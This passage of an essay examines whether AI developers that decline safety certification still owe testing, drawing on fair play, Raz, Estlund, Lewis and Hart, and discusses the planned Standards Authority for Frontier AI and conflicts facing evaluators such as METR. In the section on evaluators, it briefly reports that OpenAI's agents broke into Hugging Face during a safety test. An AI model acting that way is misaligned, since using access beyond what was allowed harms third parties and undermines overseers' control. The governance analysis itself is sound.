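Such a developer might count as an insider, because the scheme may exist largely to control what companies like it can do to the public. But *insider* could also mean a company that shares in the scheme's benefits, and Waldron's definition would need supplementing to cover that. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* argues that the distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless fairness theory supplements it. If so, a holdout that has grounds to reject the fair play argument also has some grounds to reject the natural duty argument.

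### A duty not to endanger others

A simpler argument starts with the people whom a model might hurt:

1. Nobody may expose others to a serious risk without adequate justification.
2. Releasing a frontier model can create such a risk.
3. A developer cannot know whether a release is justified until it has a reasonable idea of how large the risk is.
4. So a developer must test its model adequately or not release it.

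A developer's duty not to endanger others doesn't depend on having joined a certification scheme. A builder who drops bricks from a roof without checking for people below can't excuse it by saying he never agreed to check. Developers may dispute how dangerous a particular model is, but they need some evidence to do so, and getting it requires testing.

The argument is incomplete because it does not specify a test. One developer might use its own staff, another might hire METR, and both might learn what they needed to know. A certifier that wants them to use its procedure instead has to show why its choice should count for more than theirs.

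John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), takes an answer from Thomas Aquinas, who compared lawmaking to building a house. The general idea of a house rules out some plans, such as one with doors too low to walk through, but leaves many others open, so the builder has to choose particular dimensions. Aquinas called this kind of choice *determinatio*, or determination. Similarly, the duty to drive safely doesn't specify a speed. But once a public authority has set the limit in towns at 50 kilometres an hour, a driver doing 60 isn't excused because 60 would also have been a reasonable limit.

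Finnis argues that a community can settle on one of several reasonable solutions only by unanimity or by authority, and large communities almost never reach unanimity. If someone can settle the matter for everybody, that is a good reason to follow their decision. Klosko's *Fixed Content of Political Obligations* likewise links authority to the need to fix exactly what people must do. He describes authority as the state's right to substitute its judgement for theirs in certain areas.

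A fixed method for testing AI would also let outsiders compare results. The people at risk cannot do much with a dozen private tests that use different definitions of failure. They need some assurance that a model is safe, and a developer's private confidence does not give them that.

A developer that declines certification because it believes its system is safe has a weaker excuse than a driver who speeds on an empty road at night. The driver endangers nobody, so perhaps the speed limit can't create a duty there. But outsiders can't see that the developer's system is safe. They have only the developer's own judgement to rely on, which the certification test is meant to check.

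Determination has two limits that matter for certifiers. The chosen test must be a reasonable way of carrying out the original duty, and whoever chooses it must have the standing to do so for the public. Publishing a standard doesn't give a private certifier that standing, although a legislature or regulator can adopt the standard.

### Authority over those who know more

Joseph Raz asked when a person should follow somebody else's decision in place of their own. His answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the "normal justification thesis", can be set out in four steps:

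1. Some reasons apply to a person whatever anyone tells them to do.
2. A person may act on those reasons better by following another's directives than by relying on their own judgement.
3. Where that is so, the directives normally have authority, and the person should follow them instead of weighing the same reasons again.
4. So a certifier has authority over a developer that would handle the dangers of its models better by following the certifier.

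In later work, Raz added that authority binds people only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for themselves. This condition protects a person's choice of spouse from authority, but it gives little protection to a company deciding whether its model could help a stranger build a weapon.

Under the thesis, authority depends on who the subject is and what they know, so the same body can have authority over one person and not another. Raz's example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, a frontier developer knows how it trained its model and may employ more specialists than the certifier does. If the developer would judge the risks better alone than by following the certifier, the certifier has no authority over it.

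But expertise is only one part of good judgement. A developer deciding whether its own product is ready has a great deal of money at stake. Klosko cites the jurist Albert Venn Dicey, who thought that self-interest distorts people's judgement much more often than it makes them dishonest. An honest developer could therefore have more expertise and still make worse decisions about its own releases. The weakened commitments that *Silent Revision* traced fit this worry, though companies can also have good reasons to drop a commitment.

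The developer's bias doesn't settle the matter against it, since a certifier depends on its clients' fees and may be reluctant to fail them. The thesis requires comparing the two. A conscientious expert would be more reliable than a certifier with a poor test and a financial interest in passing its clients. A government tester with access to classified information and no fee at stake might well be more reliable than the developer, but only on questions where its methods are good.

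Coordination gives experts another reason to comply. Suppose each of five developers would delay a risky model if it were sure the others would too, but each has set its own risk threshold and none knows the others' thresholds. A common threshold would let them all hold back, even if each would have set it slightly differently. An expert can recognise this as well as anyone. Following the shared threshold helps the expert do what it already has reason to do, as long as enough of the others follow it too. Whether they do depends on what the developers expect of one another.

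The reply to the expert can therefore show why a developer should take a common test and respect a common threshold, but not that it should stop judging safety for itself once it has passed. If its own staff find a danger that the test missed, the certificate gives it no reason to ignore what they found.

### When it would be wrong to refuse

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) includes an argument that starts from consent and tries to reach the people who withhold it. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. The passenger answers that nobody put the attendant in charge. Estlund thinks the attendant has authority over the passenger anyway, for the following reasons:

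1. Consent can put one person under another's authority.
2. It is sometimes wrong to refuse that consent.
3. Just as a threat can make consent void, the wrongness of a refusal can make the refusal void.
4. So someone who would be wrong to refuse an authority is under it, as if they had consented.

Estlund calls this *normative consent*. In an AI version of the case, a government evaluator discovers during an emergency that several models can be used to attack hospitals, and tells every developer to run a particular check. A developer that refused because it objects to taking orders from the evaluator would have no better excuse than the passenger.

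The obvious objection is that a wrongful refusal is still a refusal. Someone who ought to promise to visit a sick friend and refuses has behaved badly, but they have not made a promise. In some matters, treating a refusal as void would be monstrous. If a person refuses to be touched, for example, no argument that they ought to have agreed can take the place of their agreement.

Estlund accepts this about touching, but he distinguishes permission to interfere with someone's body from authority, which only puts a person under a duty. The flight attendant may therefore have authority over the passenger without the right to drag him down the aisle. This distinction answers the worst examples but not the example of the promise, and it is hard to see why a wrongful refusal should be void for authority but not for promises.

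Another objection is that normative consent adds nothing. If refusing the evaluator is wrong because people will otherwise get hurt, the developer already has a duty to protect them. Estlund can answer that someone has to give directions in an emergency, and a general duty to help doesn't determine who. This is plausible in a plane cabin with one attendant, but less so in a market with several certifiers and plenty of time, where declining one of them may not be wrong.

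### Three developers that decline

The arguments give different results for different holdouts. Suppose that no law requires any particular test and that none of the following companies has promised to take one:

- A careful developer refuses a poor test. The test is a multiple-choice quiz about virology, which does not measure whether the model could guide someone through the practical work of making a pathogen. The developer pays independent biologists to study that harder question and acts on what they find.
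- A reckless developer refuses a good test, which has a record of finding dangerous behaviour that companies had missed. It runs no serious test of its own.
- A third developer, the shopper, avoids the strict certifier that its competitors use and pays a laxer one, which examines less and passes more.

The table gives the answer that each argument supports.

| Argument | Careful developer | Reckless developer | Shopper |
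|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Owes the certifier nothing | Owes the certifier nothing | Owes only what it agreed with the lax certifier |
| Fair play | No duty to take a test that does little good | Must contribute if the scheme supplies an indispensable good and shares its burdens fairly | Owes more if it benefits from its competitors' stricter testing on the same terms |
| Just institutions | No duty to support an ineffective scheme | Must comply if this certifier stands out from its rivals | Must use the strict certifier only if that one stands out |
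| Risk to others | Meets the duty with its own tests | Must test or not release, but may choose another adequate test | Must cover whatever the lax certifier misses |
| Raz | Does better on its own judgement, so no duty | Would do better by following the certifier, so must comply | Must follow the strict certifier if doing so would make its decisions better |
| Estlund | Does no wrong by refusing, so no duty | Must comply if it is wrong to refuse this certifier's authority | Same test, but harder to meet while there are good alternatives |

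The reckless developer has the weakest case for declining certification. Because it never agreed, it doesn't have to follow the certifier's orders, but it still has a duty not to endanger people. It could meet that duty by choosing a different test of equal quality, and would need to accept this particular one only if fair play, coordination or a public decision required it. If a company says it objects only to the certifier, it is fair to ask what it is doing about safety instead.

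The careful developer looks safe in every row only because the example stipulates that it is careful and that the quiz is a poor test. A reckless developer would describe itself in the same words, and might believe them. If the careful developer wants outsiders to accept its refusal, it has to let somebody independent examine its own tests, or at least publish enough for outsiders to judge them. It could also take the quiz alongside its own trials. Since that would take very little effort, the developer would need a better reason to refuse than that the quiz is unhelpful, such as a risk of leaking the model's weights or good evidence that the public would mistake a pass for proof of safety.

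If a legislature adopted a crude test that still measured something relevant, the test could be a reasonable way to specify the duty to test, and a careful developer would then have a moral reason to take it in addition to its own. A quiz that had no bearing on the danger would not reasonably specify that duty. Adoption would give the quiz legal force, but the developer's duty to the people at risk would still be a reason to use the better test.

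The case of a developer that shops for a laxer certifier depends largely on what "laxer" means. A certifier that requires less paperwork but detects the same dangers is more efficient. If it detects fewer dangers, the developer has saved money by leaving a risk with the public, and the certificate does not justify that under any of the arguments that apply to the developer.

A developer that chose the laxer certifier has a reasonable answer to its competitors. If the scheme's rules accept both certificates, the developer has complied with them, and its competitors should direct their complaint about unfairness partly at whoever approved that certifier. The same answer would not satisfy someone the model had harmed, because the approval did nothing to reduce the risk.

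## What makes a certifier legitimate

Several arguments for deferring to a certifier rely on the assumption that it deserves deference. Waldron's duty covers only just institutions, and a choice between reasonable tests settles which one to use only if whoever makes it has the standing to do so. This standing is usually called "legitimacy", but people use that word for two different things.

A certifier has *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to set requirements or give verdicts, and *sociological legitimacy* if the people it addresses believe it has that right. Either kind can exist without the other. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane draw this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006).

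The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had sociological legitimacy that it didn't deserve. Investors relied on its audits of the energy company Enron while it earned millions in consulting fees from the same client. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting Enron.

In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency had a mandate from the UN Security Council and sound methods, but the government whose decision mattered most did not accept its verdict. The agency, which had inspectors in Iraq, reported no evidence that the country had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The American vice president, Dick Cheney, said that the agency's head was wrong, and the United States invaded within days. American investigators later reached the same conclusion as the agency.

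A holdout can owe deference only to a certifier with normative legitimacy. A certifier that lacks it can still affect the holdout through sociological legitimacy, which determines whether customers and regulators see refusing certification as a fault.

### Three theories

Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), a widely used work on organisations, sorts sociological legitimacy by people's reasons for accepting an organisation. *Pragmatic* legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a software firm accepts a certifier because its certificates win orders. *Moral* legitimacy comes from a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing, which may concern its results, procedures, structure or leaders. *Cognitive* legitimacy comes from people taking the organisation for granted, just as few drivers ask who authorised the garage that tests their brakes. Suchman thought cognitive legitimacy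 was the hardest kind to gain but the most self-sustaining once gained.

Buchanan and Keohane ask instead when an institution deserves acceptance. They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and their standard has four parts that also fit a certifier:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something people would otherwise lack, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
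- Integrity: its conduct does not persistently depart from its own stated goals and procedures.
- Openness to challenge: outsiders can get reliable information about it, and can dispute both its decisions and the terms on which it answers for them.

The standard also requires the continuing consent of democratic states, which suits a treaty body better than a private certifier. It is deliberately weaker than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions and would have none if they waited for perfect ones.

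In *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), Julia Black argues that a regulator without a single state behind it has to satisfy several audiences, and that what wins over one may alienate another. For example, hiring engineers from the AI industry may make developers trust a certifier and campaigners distrust it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

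The most ambitious attempt to create a new certifying body for frontier AI began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers.

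The body would choose benchmarks to define a "frontier-class" model. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

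The federal version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li Jia, 2026) links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before it took further action.

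The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Li reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It would also qualify auditors, which would make it an accreditor. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, as the US Commerce Department's AI centre already does. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts in the industry about whether that centre has enough money and expertise.

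The organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-source models. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules were still undecided.

### How the plan fares

The founders have a practical reason to want a common procedure. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its most powerful models with no established rules. A trusted test might prevent a repeat, but it could not rule one out. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that the government would keep its export-control powers even under Hassabis's original plan.

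Companies outside the founding group have less to gain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. SAFA would therefore start with some pragmatic legitimacy among its founders but little among their rivals.

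Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he questions SAFA's moral legitimacy because he objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. The independent board majority in Hassabis's plan would partly answer him, but the three companies don't have to keep it. They have considered well-known people from both American parties for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. They had not formally approached everyone on the list. Such people can lend a new body some of their reputation, but Gomez would still want a say in the rules.

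The founders also cannot rely on their expertise alone. In December, all three helped draft principles that King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace. One principle, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), is that "technical power confers no right to govern". The principles are not binding, but it would be awkward for their drafters to claim authority over Cohere on the ground that they build better models.

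A body that has not opened yet cannot have cognitive legitimacy, and people on both sides have tried to make up for this with analogies. Hassabis compares the body to FINRA. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

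An industry's own inspectors can become part of ordinary life over time. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association, which became the first TÜV. TÜV organisations now inspect vehicles and medical devices.

SAFA would easily meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of minimal moral acceptability, because setting tests for AI models violates nobody's basic rights. The requirement is so minimal that almost every certifier mentioned so far would meet it.

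The comparison with alternatives is closer. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no common rules currently govern how they work with developers or what their reports include. The White House Accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December, possibly before SAFA exists to vouch for any of those auditors. Shared rules would clearly improve on this situation.

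A capable public agency might be better still. Congress had passed no new AI safety law by early December, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the November elections had made one more likely. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic co-founded SAFA, wrote on 30 November that only a legal mandate could ensure that every developer complied, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. SAFA makes most sense as a stopgap, because it would lose much of its claim to comparative benefit if Congress created such an agency.

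SAFA has no record by which to judge its integrity, but its founders have all weakened their own safety commitments. A body that fixed the meaning of those commitments could stop a developer from quietly lowering its target, but it would depend for funding on the companies most likely to miss theirs. SAFA's response the first time a founder misses a commitment will be better evidence of its integrity than anything in its charter.

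Openness to challenge is probably the weakest point. Hassabis wants the body to keep its test questions from developers, as AISI does, but that doesn't justify hiding the pass marks or the reasons for a decision. A dispute in August over the federal government's evaluation framework shows the risk of secrecy. The White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

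Developers outside SAFA could face a similar disadvantage if its thresholds later applied to them. Countries that import frontier AI would have even less say. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's proposal gave South Africa no voice in a body that could decide which models reached the country's market.

### Critics who want opposite things

Nearly every reaction to the plan illustrates Black's difficulty. In August Sacks attacked the federally supervised version as a new government regulator and called the "self" in self-regulation a "fig leaf". In September more than 20 countries and the European Union asked for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Dropping federal supervision meets part of Sacks's objection but gives these governments more reason to object,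 and restoring it would do the reverse.

SAFA therefore cannot win everyone's acceptance, and a refusal alone does not show that it lacks normative legitimacy. The reason for the refusal matters more. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and thinks each company should answer for its own products, so no redesign of SAFA would satisfy him. SAFA could meet Gomez's objection by giving smaller developers a real part in writing the rules.

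There is some evidence that Gomez means it. In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Treating Cohere's criticism of SAFA as a refusal of outside testing would be unfair, because Cohere has accepted a commitment that one of SAFA's founders has not.

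### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

FINRA resembles SAFA in that it is private and the firms it regulates pay for it. But American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resigned in protest would generally have to stop serving the public. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

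A developer could decline to join SAFA, or leave after an unwelcome finding, and go on selling its models. Stan reports that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. Without government supervision, a developer with a complaint could appeal only to a body that its competitors founded. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in TechCentral that a standard is only a suggestion without real penalties for non-compliance, and that comparable international bodies worked because they had such penalties.

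Hassabis expected the legal requirement to come later, and the history of broker regulation gives his view some support. Congress authorised self-regulating associations of brokers in 1938 but did not make brokers join one until 1983. Before then, members of FINRA's predecessor could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. The SEC also oversaw the association from the start.

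SAFA would begin without a supervisor and without legal permission to disadvantage non-members, so its founders might break competition law if they tried. American antitrust officials see no need for a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Officials do think existing law leaves room for genuine cooperation on safety, such as sharing information about threats.

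Public supervision also protects the firms that a private regulator judges. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a firm out of business on its own. If Congress gave SAFA the power to keep models off the market, a developer could make the same argument unless a public agency reviewed SAFA's decisions first.

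### Evaluators and the companies they test

SAFA would need competent auditors to vouch for, and the existing evaluators have their own problems with legitimacy. Many are small and depend on money, work or access from the developers they assess. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such dependence biases findings in favour of management, even without fraud.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it works with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses, and it has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. The conflict remains after disclosure, but readers can watch for its effects.

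Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a more ordinary commercial conflict. In September Anthropic agreed to give Accenture's evaluators access similar to an employee's. Another part of Anthropic already had a deal with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

Developers' power shows most clearly in their control over access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the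 bargaining power and that evaluators need the law to require their work. Without such a requirement, an evaluator may have to accept poor terms and lend its name to a rushed result in order to test the model at all.

The staff ties are also close. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source models, during a safety test. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR. Christiano and METR's head, Beth Barnes, were both on the list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA. If Barnes took that role, she could help write the rules that determine whether METR is qualified.

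METR replies that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to judge what a model can do. This is a good reason to hire such people, but a weaker one for putting someone with a personal connection on a particular case. An evaluator can usually assign a colleague or publish enough for others to check the work.

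Critics also object to the evaluators' outlook. Some people at METR have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement give high priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Someone could attribute a lenient report to friendship with the developer and a harsh one to the movement's fears, so a critic who wants to discredit a finding should also say what is wrong with it.

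A shared outlook is a more serious problem when evaluators choose what to test. People who worry mainly about engineered pathogens may design excellent tests for them but overlook everyday harms. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often models introduce vulnerabilities into software. Excluding evaluators who fear catastrophe would leave other gaps, so it is more sensible to add evaluators with different concerns.

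*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, offers some conditions for a sound system. Assessors must examine the most consequential ways risks arise and the harms that most affect people, and the system must protect people more than it protects AI companies. A completely independent assessor could still fail all of these conditions.

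The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted an audit. A missing audit did not prove a breach, because the law gave employers wide discretion over whether it applied to them.

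Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of a leading company's capital spending would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million on 2025 figures. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. The fund would prevent a developer from dismissing an assessor it was unhappy with. The industry as a whole would still fund the assessors, so the fund's managers would need to be independent too.

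### When holdouts found their own label

Companies that reject a certifier may create another. In 1992 governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The following year environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests. Its members vote in three equally weighted chambers, which represent economic, social and environmental interests. Many North American timber companies thought its rules too costly and intrusive. In 1994 their trade association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which at first let companies report on their own compliance.

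*Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (Cashore, 2002) examines the rivalry between the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). It argues that because no state had given either body authority, both had to win it from outside audiences such as forest owners, wood buyers and environmental groups. Cashore uses Suchman's categories of legitimacy to explain why this was difficult. Landowners mostly wanted a profitable scheme, which gave SFI a pragmatic advantage, while environmental groups thought FSC morally preferable because the industry did not control it.

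Each body changed to attract the other's supporters. SFI introduced outside audits and brought people from beyond the industry onto its board, and in 2007 it became fully independent of the trade association. FSC let manufacturers label products made only partly from certified wood. In *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), Christine Overdevest credits public comparisons between the schemes with raising the industry's standards.

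The improvement did not end the dispute, and in 2009 the campaign group ForestEthics asked the FTC to investigate SFI's environmental claims. SFI now covers more forest in the United States and Canada than FSC does, which shows that landowners accept it but does not show that it protects forests better. Cashore's account is mainly about sociological legitimacy, which a scheme can gain by being inexpensive.

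Rivalry between certifiers might do less to improve standards in AI than in forestry. Campaigners can visit a certified forest or study satellite images of it and publish what they find. They cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so a weak label could last longer before anyone exposed it. In addition, critics of the timber industry founded FSC and the industry responded with SFI, whereas the leading AI companies are planning the first body themselves. If Meta founded a rival to SAFA, the rival might set weaker requirements for developers. A rival that Cohere founded with universities and consumer groups might set stricter ones, and SAFA's founders would then have to explain why they declined it.

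## How a shared convention gives a procedure authority

If Meta or Cohere founded a rival to SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, no law would determine which body's verdict counted. Buyers and developers would probably watch one another, and most would settle on whichever body the others already used. Under certain conditions, a procedure can acquire authority this way before any government adopts it.

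### Six conditions for a convention

Most philosophers still start from the analysis of convention that David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969), according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which each person's best action depends on what they expect the others to do, and more than one arrangement would work. When a phone call cuts out, for example, one speaker has to ring back while the other waits, and neither much minds who does which. Both arrangements are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own action.

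A convention is a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions, simplified from a later version of Lewis's definition, which must nearly always hold. Suppose the regularity is that developers report their safety tests on one common form:

1. Everyone conforms. All the developers use the form.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
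3. This belief gives each of them a reason to conform. A developer uses the form because readers will want to compare its results with everyone else's.
4. People generally prefer full conformity to slightly less than full conformity. If nine developers use the form, they would rather the tenth did too, and so would the tenth.
5. Some other regularity could have met conditions 3 and 4. A different form would have served.
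6. Everyone knows all of this, knows that the others know it, and so on.

A convention can arise without an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything. Similarly, a developer that has signed nothing can have a practical reason to use the common form, though only as long as the others keep using it. Ignoring the form would be inconvenient, but whether it would also wrong anyone depends on moral arguments such as fair play.

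The same mechanism can give a body authority. Suppose developers get into the habit of running whatever tests are on SAFA's current list. When SAFA adds a test, each developer expects the others to run it, and so has a new reason to run it too. SAFA's decision creates this reason whether or not the test has merit. SAFA's power is limited, though, because if it added an absurd test, developers would stop expecting each other to comply.

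The participants need not like the arrangement equally. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets a payoff of 1.5 from meeting at their own favourite place, 1 from meeting at the other's, and at most 0.5 if they miss each other, so each does best by going wherever the other goes. Similarly, Cohere could think SAFA's tests worse than its own and still gain by running them, if customers compared suppliers on those tests. Lewis's original definition required people to have roughly the same preferences about every combination of actions. Competitors rarely do, but Lewis later dropped the requirement.

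Condition 4 is harder to meet. A developer that would profit from being the only one to skip a test wants the others to run it but doesn't want to run it itself. If many developers have this preference, running the test is not a convention in Lewis's sense, even if all of them currently run it.

Secrecy is a problem for conditions 2 and 6. The signatories of the White House Accord signed in public, so each knows that the others signed and that the others know this too. But if each company hires its own auditor and keeps the report private, none can tell whether its rivals are doing what they promised. Each would then have less reason to keep its own promise, unless it wanted the audit anyway.

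### The shared practice of officials

H. L. A. Hart argued that law rests on a similar convention. A county council's by-law may be valid because a minister's order authorised it, and the order may be valid because an Act of Parliament authorised the minister, but no further enactment authorises Parliament. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart attributed Parliament's authority to a practice, shared by judges and other officials, of treating what it enacts as law. He called the standard they follow the *rule of recognition*. According to Kramer's *In Defense of Hart*, officials use it to identify which norms belong to their legal system.

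The practice is more than a habit, because officials who depart from it expect criticism and their colleagues think the criticism justified. If a judge began enforcing a golf club's resolutions as statutes, for example, other judges would think this wrong as well as unusual.

Certification has a comparable chain of authority. Anthropic's certificate counts because Schellman issued it, and Schellman's certificates count because ANAB accredits Schellman. ANAB's accreditation counts because buyers, certifiers and other accreditors treat it as counting, so the chain ends in a shared practice rather than a further authorisation. The same is true of Parliament's authority, so this alone is not a reason to dismiss a certifier.

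Lewis's convention requires cooperation from nearly everyone it covers, while Hart's rule of recognition requires only that officials share the practice. Three holdouts among ten developers could therefore prevent a convention from forming. But a motorist who denies that Parliament may set speed limits still gets a fine, and the denial doesn't weaken the rule. Holdouts have something close to a veto while a procedure depends on developers' expectations of one another, and they lose it if officials start to treat the procedure as law.

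Many legal philosophers doubt that a practice can explain why anybody ought to follow it. Ronald Dworkin suggested that Hart could answer this doubt by saying that officials have the kind of reason people have to follow any convention, such as the need to coordinate. Hart accepted the suggestion. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Julie Dickson argues that this was a mistake. In her view, what officials do is needed only to identify the law, and any good reasons a judge has to apply it come from political morality.

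Dickson's distinction is useful here whether or not she is right about Hart. If everyone treats ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for AI management, a newcomer learns which standard a customer means, but that alone does not give it a reason to get certified. Coordination may be a reason, but only if the newcomer gains something by doing what the others do.

### Greenwich and the French clock

In October 1884, delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a prime meridian, the line from which longitude is measured. The Earth's rotation fixes the equator, but nothing in nature fixes the prime meridian, so the delegates could have picked any line of longitude. The French wanted a neutral one that crossed neither Europe nor America. The conference rejected that idea and chose Greenwich by 22 votes to 1, with San Domingo against and France and Brazil abstaining.

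The choice of Greenwich mostly confirmed what sailors were already doing. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian engineer among the delegates, showed the conference that ships carrying about 72% of the world's tonnage navigated by it. The delegates had no power to bind their governments, and France went on setting its clocks by Paris.

Over the next 25 years Belgium, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain adopted times based on Greenwich. In March 1911 France passed a law that made its legal time the mean time of Paris, slowed by 9 minutes and 21 seconds. That is Greenwich time, though the law does not mention Greenwich. France had adopted the outcome of the vote without conceding that the conference could decide for it.

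A developer or state that declines certification can come to follow a certifier's recommendations while still denying that the certifier has authority over it. A certifier concerned mainly with conduct should be satisfied with this result. For example, the United States rejects central control of AI by international bodies, but it could write a certifier's tests into its own rules under an American name.

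France had an unusually easy choice, however. Keeping its own time protected its pride but gave it no advantage over its neighbours, and it didn't have to worry that Greenwich was the wrong meridian. France still took 27 years to switch. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a testing procedure that spread that slowly would miss many generations of them.

### When refusing pays

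Lewis takes another of his examples from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. Each should stay only if the others will. Certification can work like this, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a hunter's choice depends on the value of the rabbit.

Suppose ten developers each decide whether to get certified. Certification costs 3, and a certified developer gains 0.5 for every other certified developer, because buyers trust the industry more and can compare more of its products. If *k* others are certified, getting certified is worth 0.5*k* − 3. If refusing is worth *r*, the two choices are worth the same when *k* = 2 × (3 + *r*).

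| Case | Value of refusing | Others needed for joining to break even | If all ten are certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage in refusing | 0 | 6 | Each gets 1.5 and has no reason to leave |
| Refusing brings a lead over rivals | 2 | 10, but there are only 9 | Each gets 1.5 and could get 2 by leaving |
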